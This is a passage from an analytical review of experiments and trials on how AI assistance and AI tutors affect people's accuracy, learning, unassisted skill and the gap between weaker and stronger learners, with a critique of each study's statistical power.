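People in Fernandes and colleagues' second study also had little sense of which of their answers were wrong. If we take one right and one wrong answer from the same person, that person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a weak signal makes it hard to reject the AI's errors without also rejecting many of its right answers.

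Without AI, low scorers usually overestimate themselves more than high scorers do, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues report that the effect disappeared with AI, according to a statistical model that separates general overconfidence from poor knowledge of one's own skill. The lowest-scoring quarter still overestimated themselves more than the highest-scoring quarter, though the gap was smaller than in the group without AI. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled without making them more aware of how they were doing.

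In both studies, people who rated their own technical understanding of AI highly tended to overestimate their scores slightly more. They may have been confident people who also overrated their knowledge of AI.

### When the AI makes its own mistakes

In ordinary use, nobody plants errors in the AI's answers as Shaw and Nave did, and a user can often get a better answer by asking a better question. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two AI models. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 39%. After adjustment for question difficulty, GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 points and Llama by 16, even though Llama alone did worse than the average participant.

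People who did worse without AI gained more from using it. Riedl and Weidmann report that AI shrank the skill gap by 59%, but that is the fall in variance, the square of the standard deviation. The standard deviation of ability itself fell by about 35%. Some of this fall reflects a ceiling on scores.

Riedl and Weidmann estimate that differences in solo ability mattered about 46% as much with AI as without it, with a plausible range of 24% to 77%. Much of the remaining variation in performance with AI came from a separate skill at working with it, so someone who was average alone could be among the best with AI, and vice versa.

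It is less certain how separate the two skills are. The correlation between them was 0.34 across all participants, but many had answered only three questions alone, which is a very rough measure of ability. Among those who had answered six, the correlation was 0.64. Riedl and Weidmann calculate that solo ability cannot predict at least 38% of the variation in skill with AI, so there is good evidence for some separate skill.

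To find out what this skill consists of, Riedl and Weidmann had AI models score participants' messages for signs that the writer was thinking about what the chatbot knew and needed to be told. People whose messages showed more of these signs gained more from AI. The link with how well they performed without AI was weaker and could have been due to chance. However, a message that tells the chatbot what it needs to know may get a better answer whatever its writer was thinking, and Riedl and Weidmann say they cannot establish cause.

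Riedl and Weidmann's results differ from Shaw and Nave's in two relevant ways. First, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people switched from a right answer to a wrong one on about 9% of questions with GPT-4o and 12% with Llama, and that among people who would have been right alone, more able people were just as likely to switch. Second, people improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. Shaw and Nave instructed their chatbot to give a particular wrong answer, whereas an ordinary chatbot may correct itself when a user questions a step.

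A second dataset supports this explanation. Its 1,621 participants saw the AI's recommendation and the reasons for it but could not reply. Riedl and Weidmann found that people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. Participants also differed widely in how readily they deferred to the AI, so those who did best with this AI might not do best with one that made more or fewer mistakes.

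Forecasting is a harder test of judgment because nobody can look up the answer. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of refugees and migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December 2023. One group used a version of GPT-4 Turbo instructed to follow good forecasting practice, and another used a version instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group used a weaker chatbot told not to make forecasts. Both versions of GPT-4 Turbo reduced errors by about a quarter compared with the control group.

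Schoenegger and colleagues expected weaker forecasters to gain more, but the more and less skilled halves gained almost the same amount. This is weak evidence that skill makes no difference. They measured skill with a few quick forecasts, and in the control group the half rated more skilled did not do significantly better on the main questions. The estimates are also imprecise, so the more skilled half could have gained anywhere from 50% to 150% as much as the less skilled half.

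The overconfident assistant's success suggests that people did not simply copy it. When the researchers asked it directly how many AI papers would appear on a research website in December 2023, its forecast was more than four times the true number. Yet people who used it had smaller errors on that question than the control group. The overconfident assistant's overall result depended partly on one confusing question about Bitcoin. Without that question, it still cut errors by 29%, compared with 41% for the assistant with good instructions.

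Riedl and Weidmann expect skill at working with AI to matter more as AI improves, because in their data it helped most on questions the AI tended to get right. In the worked example, better AI instead leaves the strong user less to contribute. But the example assumes that everyone gets the same answer from the AI, which is roughly what would happen if they all pasted in a multiple-choice question. When the answer depends on what users ask and which details they supply, skilled users could get more out of a stronger model. Results from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both older models, can't show which effect is larger with the models of late 2026.

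## Experiments that test people after the AI is taken away

Most of the experiments described so far scored what people and AI produced together. The closest measure of people's own skill comes from experiments in which everyone first takes a test without AI. A randomly chosen half then studies or practises with AI while the other half does the same work unaided, and everyone takes another test without AI. Because nobody has help in the final test, any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from what people know, what they can do and how hard they try. If that test comes minutes after practice, scores can still reflect memories of the practice problems or a temporary loss of motivation.

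Researchers also have to compare AI's effects on weaker and stronger people to see whether the gap in their unassisted skill has changed, but few do. Dang and Nguyen point out that experiments on AI in education have concentrated on average effects.

### Fractions and reading with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first two, people solved increasingly difficult fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model had already been given each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" and copy the result. After 10 to 15 minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. The third experiment followed the same design with reading comprehension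 questions from SAT practice materials. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

| | Solved, had AI earlier | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, had AI earlier | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (307 people) | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

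The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They left out anyone who got fewer than three of the 12 practice problems right, to exclude people who could not do fractions. But such people in the AI group could pass by copying GPT-5's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If those 47 people had been kept in and had solved a tenth of the test problems, the groups would have solved 57% and 56% of the problems, which is almost no difference.

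In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave everyone a pretest of three easy fraction problems before anyone had AI, and excluded people who solved none. This time the exclusions removed about 12% of each group. The control group also got a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, so that both groups lost something before the test. The harm was smaller, at 0.19 SD (p = 0.02), and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. In the reading experiment, the loss was 0.42 SD and the difference in skipping was statistically significant.

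Some of the drop in correct answers seems to come from reduced effort. In the second and third experiments, skipping rose by about half as much as correct answers fell. People had just got used to instant answers and earned nothing extra for correct ones, so they may not have thought the last three problems worth the trouble. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they are capable of, but they did not test either explanation. A drop in motivation would matter for critical thinking, which depends on willingness as well as ability, but it might fade within a day. Repeating the final test a day later, with a bonus for each correct answer, would help show how much of the drop reflects lost skill.

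At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used it. The 61% who mostly asked for answers had solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification had solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who prefer hints may be more diligent to begin with, so these scores don't establish that asking for answers did harm or that asking for hints was harmless. The other 12% said they had not used the AI, and they solved 89% of the problems. The AI can hardly have made people who didn't use it so much better than the control group, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. All the groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest was three easy fraction problems, which are a poor measure of ability or motivation.

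The average loss of 6 points doesn't have this problem, because the experiment assigned the AI at random. If only the people who asked for answers were harmed, they lost an average of about 10 points (6 divided by 0.61). The experiment cannot establish whether the harm was limited to them.

Liu and colleagues warn that students with fewer academic resources may be the most vulnerable. They do not test this in their main results, and a three-question pretest would be a poor way to separate weaker participants from stronger ones.

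### Gains that partly lasted a week

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite average effect among 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a selective American college. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write a 500-word essay on it. Half were allowed to use AI, and about 70% of those did, nearly always ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Everyone then took a five-question test without AI. About a week later, they took a ten-question test and wrote a new essay on the same topic, again without AI. They had not known more tests were coming, and hardly any had read up on the topic in between.

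Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 SD) and 3.9 points higher a week later (0.21 SD), so about half of the gain in points lasted. In a July 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes had put the lasting share at about three quarters, so the figure is sensitive to details of the analysis. The later gain is also less certain than the earlier one (p = 0.068). However, students with AI were more likely to admit breaking the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the immediate effect to 0.15 SD. Nobody seems to have broken the rules on the second test.

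The tests mostly measured knowledge. The essays came closer to measuring critical thinking, because students had to analyse how ideas were related and support their argument with evidence. An AI model and human graders who did not know which students had used AI rated the AI group's unaided essays 0.24 SD higher, though this too could be chance (p = 0.083). The clearest improvement was in the use of evidence and examples, at 0.35 SD.

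In the July version, Contractor and Reyes divided the students into quarters by college grades and by SAT score. Access to AI raised test scores by only 0.05 SD in the bottom quarter by grades and 0.06 SD in the bottom quarter by SAT score. The other three quarters by grades gained between 0.19 and 0.29 SD. Among the SAT quarters, the third gained the most, 0.40 SD. Contractor and Reyes suggest that AI may widen the gap between the weakest students and the rest.

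This is one of the few direct estimates of a change in the unassisted gap, but it is extremely imprecise. Each quarter contains about 50 students, some with AI and some without. By Gelman's formula, the typical error in comparing the effects on two such quarters is about 0.4 SD, which is larger than the difference in effect between any two quarters. Even the weakest quarter had an average SAT score of 1185, higher than the scores of about 75% of Americans who take the test.

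Contractor and Reyes also compared students by how they used AI. A research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and classified use as augmentation, where students asked for explanations or feedback, or automation, where they had the AI do the work. The table shows how far each type of user was above or below students without AI, in standard deviations.

| | First test | First essay, AI allowed | Test a week later | Essay a week later |
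|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation (61% of users) | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Both (27%) | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Automation (9%) | 0.29 | 1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

Students who handed the writing to ChatGPT submitted by far the best essays, but a week later their advantage had gone. Here too, students chose how to use the AI, and this group was only about seven people, or 9% of users. The categories are also not clear-cut. For the July version, an AI model had sorted the logs and classed 32% of users as automation users. Students in the middle row, who asked for explanations and also had ChatGPT write for them, did about as well a week later as those who only asked for explanations, so delegating some of the writing did not obviously hurt their later performance.

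To see whether their result was unusual, Contractor and Reyes pooled 24 estimates from 14 other randomised studies that tested people without AI. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 SD, and the true average is probably between 0.08 and 0.29 SD. In the July version, the results range from a loss of 0.19 SD among Turkish school students who used an unrestricted chatbot to a gain of 0.86 SD among students who reviewed engineering material with a structured set of prompts.

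The pooled average of 0.19 SD depends on which studies count. The July rules required participants to be students, which excludes Liu and colleagues' online adults and any experiment on professional programmers. Some of the included trials gave students an AI with guardrails, which offered hints but withheld full answers, or put a teacher in charge of how students used the AI. The average is therefore not a good estimate of what happens when people simply get a chatbot, and it doesn't measure whether gaps in skill widen or narrow.

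### Skill at using AI as a new source of inequality

Anand and Idan (2026) studied who benefits from generative AI in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use textbooks, videos, other people or anything else except a language model. On the final exam, taken without AI, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

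Anand and Idan found that "AI interaction competence", which they define as skill at writing prompts, checking the output and refining it, predicted who gained more from ChatGPT. Grades and scores on an earlier exam did not significantly predict this. Beginners who scored highly on this competence gained the most. Anand and Idan conclude that AI reduces old academic inequalities but creates a new one.

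The conclusion depends on how the researchers measured students' competence with language models, and the paper contradicts itself on this. Its description of the survey that students filled in beforehand lists this competence among the things they rated in themselves. Its results section says that students did not rate it and that the researchers inferred it from behaviour, but doesn't explain which behaviour or how they scored it. A self-rating might reflect confidence or enthusiasm for AI. A score based on how people used ChatGPT during the three days would exist only for those who had access to it, and would partly measure how well their studying was going. The competence also overlaps with what the exam tests, since someone who has learned to use language models well has probably picked up some of the subject being taught.

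The study found no effect of grades, but it was too small to rule one out. Even with all 179 students in the main comparison, it could reliably have detected only a difference of about 0.84 SD or more between the gains of weaker and stronger students. The actual comparison was smaller, because 29 students dropped out, 20 of them from the group without ChatGPT, and others were in special versions of the ChatGPT group. Anand and Idan's exploratory analysis also suggests that students' starting level did matter. Without ChatGPT, students with the lowest starting scores improved most, which helped them catch up. With ChatGPT, the gains were more even, and students who knew very little at the start got no obvious extra benefit. If this pattern is real, ChatGPT left a wider gap in unassisted performance than ordinary study would have.

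They also report that beginners' scores were about 47% more spread out with ChatGPT than without it. Uneven dropout could explain part of this difference. If the beginners who were struggling without ChatGPT left, the remaining scores in that group would look artificially similar.

Some of the beginners with ChatGPT got a concept map listing the main topics and the order in which to study them. They averaged 45%, compared with 38% for those without the map, and the standard deviation of their scores was 14 points instead of 22. Students with low AI interaction competence seemed to benefit most from the map. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

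Anand and Idan do not give the number of students in each of these groups, so the result is hard to interpret. They describe the difference in averages as weakly significant. If each group had 20 students, a simple test on the published averages would give a p-value of about 0.24, and the difference in spread would fall just short of the usual threshold for significance. No group had the map without ChatGPT, so maps may help anyone who studies alone. Students could also bring a page of notes to the exam, so those with ChatGPT may have brought some of its output with them.

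### Programmers who learned less and writers who learned more

To support their model, Aouad and colleagues cite a coding trial, Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). Developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant, and then took a test without AI. Those who had the assistant scored about 0.74 SD lower, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*. As in the fractions experiment, learning varied with how people used the assistant. Contractor and Reyes report that developers who asked it to explain the code it had written did better than those who delegated the work or repeatedly asked it to fix their errors.

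*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar loss among 55 programming students. On a quiz about their work taken just after they handed it in, students who had used AI scored 41%, compared with 53% for those who had not. Only 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of code from their own submission, compared with 85% of the others. The AI group also scored lower on a later quiz. But these questions favour people who typed the code themselves. A student could forget the code and still have learned how to write such a program, so the quiz is better evidence about memory than about skill.

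AI had the opposite effect in an experiment on writing. Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, had people practise writing with or without an AI tool and tested them without it a day later. Those who had practised with AI improved more, despite putting in less effort. Contractor and Reyes report the advantage as 0.41 standard deviations on a test of writing cover letters. Practising with AI was also more effective than getting comments from experienced human editors or looking up examples and tips online.

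In a third experiment, people who only saw a cover letter written by AI, without practising, did as well as those who had practised with the tool. Lira and colleagues suggest that people may learn from the AI's examples. This is plausible for cover letters, because much of the skill lies in knowing what a good one looks like. If so, people who did not already know this would probably gain the most, which would narrow the gap in unassisted performance on this task. But they might only have learned a template, which may not help them argue a case in a different kind of document.

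### What the AI replaced

The results probably differ partly because a good cover letter can serve as a model for the next one, while the answer to one fraction problem doesn't help with another. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the control group spent the session practising exactly what they would be tested on. The people who copied answers missed that practice and gained little from the answers. At Middlebury, the control group had to search for information and write, but the knowledge tests measured neither. Students with AI spent slightly less of their time writing and slightly more of it reading and searching, which prepared them better for those tests.

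It also matters whether people can finish early. At Middlebury, both groups had 35 minutes and used nearly all of them, so students could not use AI to finish early. The programming students could, and on one task those with AI worked for about 6 minutes while the others worked for more than 11. Contractor and Reyes cite research on Chinese secondary school students in which AI users' lower exam scores came mainly from those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored the same as those students. Contractor and Reyes note that their own result concerns how much students learn in a fixed time, not how much time they would choose to spend.

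*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* reports an experiment on effort in which 124 adults used clues to put six objects in order. During the middle 20 minutes, two of the three groups could give up a few points to learn where one object went. Afterwards, all three groups were equally accurate without help, but the group that had lost the fewest points per hint took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had had no help. The share of time people spent working alone before asking for help weakly predicted how much they improved, but the number of times they asked did not. People chose when to ask, so this link may not be causal.

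The writers in Lira and colleagues' experiment tried less and learned more, which suggests that effort doesn't fully explain learning. This result also counts against the assumption in Aouad and colleagues' model that skill comes only from effort. Contractor and Reyes's model allows AI to either increase or reduce learning. In the model, a student divides effort between research and writing, and learns from both. AI can act as a tutor, which helps the student learn more from each minute of research. It can also write the essay, and then the student's own work no longer improves the grade, so the student does less of it and learns less. On average, AI improves learning when the gains from tutoring outweigh the losses from delegation.

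Experiments that randomly steered people towards one type of AI use or another provide some evidence that the type of use matters. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four of them, learners nudged towards using AI as a tutor scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on tests afterwards.

The timing of the tests explains less. Liu and colleagues found losses within minutes, and Contractor and Reyes found gains both within the hour and a week later. Even a week is too short for losses that build up slowly through lack of practice to appear in any of these experiments.

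### Who delegates

The gap in unassisted skill depends largely on whether weaker people delegate more than stronger ones. In Contractor and Reyes's model, students have the AI write the essay when its version is good enough compared with what they could write themselves. Weaker writers should therefore delegate more readily, unless they care more about learning. A better AI would lead more students to delegate, but it would presumably also be a better tutor.

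So far there is little evidence that people with weaker skills delegate more to AI. At Middlebury, grades did not predict who used AI, though using it is not the same as delegating to it. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in pretest scores between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints. In Argentina, less educated participants were no more likely than others to use AI heavily while spending little time on the task.

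Even a clear difference in delegation might change the gap only slightly. Suppose delegating costs a person c points on a later test, and that a share w of weaker people and a share s of stronger people delegate. Then:

increase in the unassisted gap = c(w − s)

If delegating lowers a person's score by 10 points, roughly the loss in the second fractions experiment, and 70% of weaker people delegate compared with 50% of stronger people, the gap between the two groups grows by 2 points. Scores in that experiment had a standard deviation of about 34 points, so this increase is about 0.06 SD. By Gelman's formula, an experiment would need about 36,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The gap could grow much more if weaker people also lost more each time they delegated, or if small losses added up over years.

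### How large a change these experiments could detect

None of the experiments in this section could reliably detect a modest change in the gap between weaker and stronger people working without AI. The last column of the table uses Gelman's formula to calculate the smallest difference between AI's effects on weaker and stronger people that each experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting. The calculation assumes that half the participants had AI, and that half of those with AI and half of those without it were weaker.

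| | People | Average effect on unassisted scores | Smallest detectable difference in effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions experiment | 585 | −0.19 SD | 0.46 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 | −0.42 SD | 0.86 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | 205 | +0.21 SD | 0.78 SD |
| Anand and Idan | 179 at most | about +0.33 SD | 0.84 SD |
| *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* | 124 | slower, equally accurate | 1.0 SD |
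| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | 55 | about −0.7 SD | 1.5 SD |

In the largest of these experiments, if all of the harm from AI had fallen on the weaker half, the effects on the two halves would have differed by 0.38 SD, and the experiment would still have had more than a one-in-three chance of missing that difference. A pretest that had a correlation of 0.7 with the final test would help by reducing the figures in the last column by about 30%. Even the Argentine experiment, with about twice as many people, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.33 SD or more.

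The few comparisons of weaker and stronger people disagree on whether the gap widens or narrows. At Middlebury the weakest quarter gained least. Contractor and Reyes also mention an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Both results suggest that the unassisted gap widens. In the logic puzzle experiment, people who started out weaker improved more, but this result combines people who had AI with people who never did, so it does not show that AI helped weaker people catch up. The Argentine follow-up test pointed towards a narrower gap, but the result was not statistically significant.

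Researchers could learn more by pooling the data they already have. The 13 trials in Contractor and Reyes's July list had about 5,100 participants in total. If the original teams shared individual records and had measured baseline skill in comparable ways, researchers could detect a difference in effects as small as about 0.16 SD. The actual minimum would be somewhat higher because some trials assigned whole classes to AI, and students in the same class tend to resemble one another.

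## Trials of AI tutors over weeks and terms

In the experiments where researchers took the AI away, people had used it for at most a few days, too little time for differences in practice to build up. School and university trials last longer. In three recent ones, students had an AI tutor for between eight weeks and two school years, and researchers compared their test scores or grades with those of students without one.

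An AI tutor can widen the gap between stronger and weaker students when they work without it. Stronger students may be more likely to use the tutor, may put in more time and effort when they do, or may learn more from each hour. Schools need to know which of these is happening, because scheduling the same hours with the tutor for everyone won't make students learn equally fast.

### How practice time alone can widen a gap

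A group's average gain from a tutor is roughly:

gain = u × h × r

Here u is the share of the group who use the tutor, h is the number of hours each user practises, and r is how much each user learns per hour. Suppose all students use the tutor and learn 0.007 SD per hour, which is about the rate in the Tennessee trial described below. If practice is optional, stronger students might practise for 30 hours a year and weaker students for 10. The stronger students would then gain 0.21 SD and the weaker ones 0.07 SD, so the gap would grow by 0.14 SD even though both groups learn the same amount per hour.

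| | Hours, weaker | Hours, stronger | SD per hour, weaker | SD per hour, stronger | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional practice | 10 | 30 | 0.007 | 0.007 | +0.14 SD |
| Timetabled practice | 20 | 20 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Timetabled, unequal learning | 20 | 20 | 0.005 | 0.009 | +0.08 SD |
| Weaker students only | 20 | 0 | 0.007 | – | −0.14 SD |

In the third row, a timetable gives all students the same amount of practice, but the gap still widens. Weaker students would need 36 hours of practice to keep up with stronger students who do 20. The table assumes that the thirtieth hour adds as much skill as the first. If later hours add less, extra practice widens the gap by less.

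Voluntary practice tends to be very unequal. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) review research on earlier educational software. They report that the median American user of Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, practises for only a few hours a year, and that better-off families are the most likely to take up optional resources. The most impressive results often come from the small minority of students who practise most. Those students chose to practise, so their results probably overstate how much the software would help other students.

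### Eight weeks with Gemini in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half the classes to use a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini chatbot, which mostly asked guiding questions and rarely gave solutions. Teachers planned and led the lessons, and students worked in pairs on a shared device. Classes averaged about 15 hours with Gemini, more than the 12 that Google had requested. An outside company wrote the maths tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.

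Gemini raised scores by an average of 0.26 SD, though the true effect could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Stronger students gained more, with an effect 0.195 SD larger for each SD higher they started. By that estimate, Gemini raised scores by about 0.45 SD for students who started one SD above average and by about 0.06 SD for those who started one SD below.

This is much stronger statistical evidence of a widening unassisted gap (p = 0.002) than any of the shorter experiments produced. The estimate of the average effect is imprecise because there were only 48 classes, and they differed in their teachers and much else. But stronger and weaker students sat in the same classes, so differences between classes matter less when comparing the two groups' gains.

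Compared with ordinary lessons, Gemini left the gap between stronger and weaker students about twice as wide. The researchers' estimates imply that two students in the same school and grade who started one SD apart ended about 0.38 SD apart with Gemini and about 0.19 SD apart without it. Regression to the mean probably explains much of the shrinkage in both groups, so comparing only scores before and after might have led the researchers to conclude that Gemini narrowed the gap.

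Some of the advantage of "stronger" students may come from being in grade 8. All the benefit came in that grade, where Gemini raised scores by about 0.35 SD, while grade 7 students with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it. Both grades took the same tests, and the grade 8 students had already covered the topics once, so they probably started with higher scores. Google analysed grade and starting score separately, so its figures do not establish how much the gap widened among classmates.

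Teachers scheduled the sessions, so stronger students can't have gained more simply by choosing to use the tutor more often. It is harder to tell whether they worked harder or learned more from the same effort, because students shared devices and the researchers could not link conversations to individual scores. In some pairs, the stronger student may have done most of the thinking. Google suspects that low motivation and poor reading and digital skills held weaker students back. The trial does not support the reading explanation, since students who started with better English gained no more from Gemini than others did.

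### Two years of remedial maths in Tennessee

Oreopoulos and Low tested an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years, giving it only to students who were behind. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in existing remedial maths sessions. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but does not give answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included practice software without a chatbot.

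The programme raised maths scores by an average of 0.06 SD over a school year, and by about 0.08 SD in the second year, when students practised more. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for students who stayed in the remedial sessions throughout the second year. They attribute these gains mainly to the exercises rather than the AI, because other research has found that students learn about as much per hour from Khan Academy without Khanmigo.

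Students made little use of the AI tutor, Khanmigo. In the second year, 96% of them messaged it at least once, but the median student did so in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts. In January 2026, Khan Academy set the chat window to open by default, but students did not message the tutor noticeably more.

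The timetable set aside time for practice, but students could choose whether to message the tutor, and their use varied widely. The most active tenth of students messaged Khanmigo in at least 40% of their exercise sessions, and the least active tenth did so in fewer than 3%. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news outlet, that the technology can already tutor keen students well, but that most students don't use it that way. If keen students also tend to be the stronger ones, a tutor that responds only when asked will benefit them more, even when all students spend the same time practising.

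Oreopoulos and Low found no sign that students who started with higher scores gained more. For each SD of starting score, the effect per term was 0.013 SD larger, with a plausible range from about −0.07 to 0.09 SD. This is compatible with the Sierra Leone result because the average effect in Tennessee was very small. If it had favoured stronger students in the same proportion as in Sierra Leone, the figure would have been only about 0.04 SD, well within the range. The schools had also selected these students because they were behind, so the comparison does not include strong students.

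The programme may have narrowed the gap between these students and the rest of their grade. They started about two thirds of an SD below their grade's average, so a gain of 0.06 SD in a year would close roughly a tenth of that gap, as long as other students did not get the same help. The programme is cheap, at about $15 per student per year, but Oreopoulos and Low note that intensive human tutoring produces larger gains.

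### Who learns more from an hour of practice

The best evidence on learning per hour comes from research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor. In *Computer-Assisted Learning in the Real World* (2026), Eames and colleagues compared classrooms that practised for different amounts of time. According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, an hour of practice raised scores by 0.0047 SD on average, and by less for weaker students. The classrooms were not assigned at random, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. If the estimate is right, weaker students would fall further behind even with equal practice time, as in the third row of the table.

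Aouad and colleagues cite the research as evidence that more able students gain more because they invest more "complementary effort". More effort need not mean more hours. A student who works out why an answer was wrong puts more effort into the same hour than one who clicks through to the next exercise, and will probably learn more. If nobody measures that effort, a difference in effort will look like a difference in how fast students learn.

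The Tennessee records fit this explanation. Among students with the same starting score, those who mastered one more skill per week ended the term 0.015 SD higher. Once Oreopoulos and Low accounted for skills mastered, neither extra minutes of practice nor extra chats with Khanmigo made a difference. These are only correlations, and students who master skills quickly may have other advantages. But they suggest that skills mastered matter more than minutes of practice, so giving students equal minutes may not give them equal gains.

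### A university tutor that few students opened

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. Randomly chosen instructors got a GPT-4o study assistant for their courses that could draw on course materials, and students could choose whether to use it. Among sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant got final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 SD, which is less certain (p < 0.10).

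The assistant itself is unlikely to have done this much harm. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used it, and that about 40% of those had a single session. If the assistant harmed only the people who used it, they would have lost an average of about 2.5 SD (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 SD, which would require a drop of 6 SD among users, and that is even less plausible.

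Access could have affected students who never opened the assistant, perhaps by suggesting that their instructor approved of AI in general. With only 30 instructors, there is also a serious possibility that the two groups taught or marked differently by chance. Bartanen adds that only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards answers. The others mostly left it in its default mode, which answers directly. The trial is therefore weak evidence about AI tutoring, whatever caused the lower grades.

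Stronger students may not always take up optional tools more readily. In the trial, students with better high school grades were generally less likely to use the assistant than those in the bottom quarter, though not all of these differences were statistically significant. But about 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, while only 11% were for practice or help preparing for tests, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. Weaker students could use such a tool more often and still fall behind if stronger students spent that time working through problems.

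Liu, Sweet and colleagues estimate that grades fell more than twice as much among students whose parents had not been to university as among other students. This would widen a social gap, but the estimate is subject to the same doubts as the overall result. Parents' education is also only a rough guide to how skilled a student was at the start. In *Same researcher, opposite results*, Barshay (2026) contrasts the trial with another study, which found hints that a little maths practice with AI might help struggling middle school students.

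### Whether teachers and timetables can equalise use

Students may barely use an AI tutor even when schools set time aside for it. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor in elementary schools. Students were supposed to have two 30-minute sessions a week, but they averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. Students who also had a human tutor to encourage them used the AI more, but Oreopoulos and Low report that this did not improve their reading.

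Closer supervision seems to have worked better in India. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, by Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, tested whether more structured support would increase practice and learning in 83 government boarding schools that all had access to Khan Academy, and reports large gains. Together with the 15 hours of use in Sierra Leone, this suggests that schools can largely remove differences in who practises if adults organise the sessions and make sure they happen.

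Relying on teachers can open a different gap, between students with better and worse teachers. FutureEd describes a randomised trial that gave an AI assistant to teachers instead of students. Students whose teachers had been weaker instructors before the trial scored lower on their final exams. The lead researcher, Alp Sungu, suggests that teachers may have handed work over to the AI. By contrast, in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, which Oreopoulos and Low also review, AI gave human tutors suggestions during sessions. Students' mastery of topics rose by four percentage points, and students of the least experienced tutors gained the most.

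Requiring all students to use the same tutor for the same time therefore addresses only part of the problem. In Sierra Leone, teachers scheduled the sessions and stronger students still gained more. A school that wants to narrow the gap could instead give weaker students extra time with the tutor, as in Tennessee. It would also have to get them to work through their mistakes, since how students use the tutor seems to matter more than how long they use it.

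### From school maths to critical thinking

None of these trials tested critical thinking in general. The tests in Sierra Leone and Tennessee covered topics such as fractions, algebra and geometry. A student who improves at these may not get better at judging a news report or a business plan, because skills tend to transfer poorly between subjects. The Maryland grades came from a wider range of courses, including the humanities, but final grades depend on knowledge, meeting deadlines and any help with coursework as well as on reasoning.

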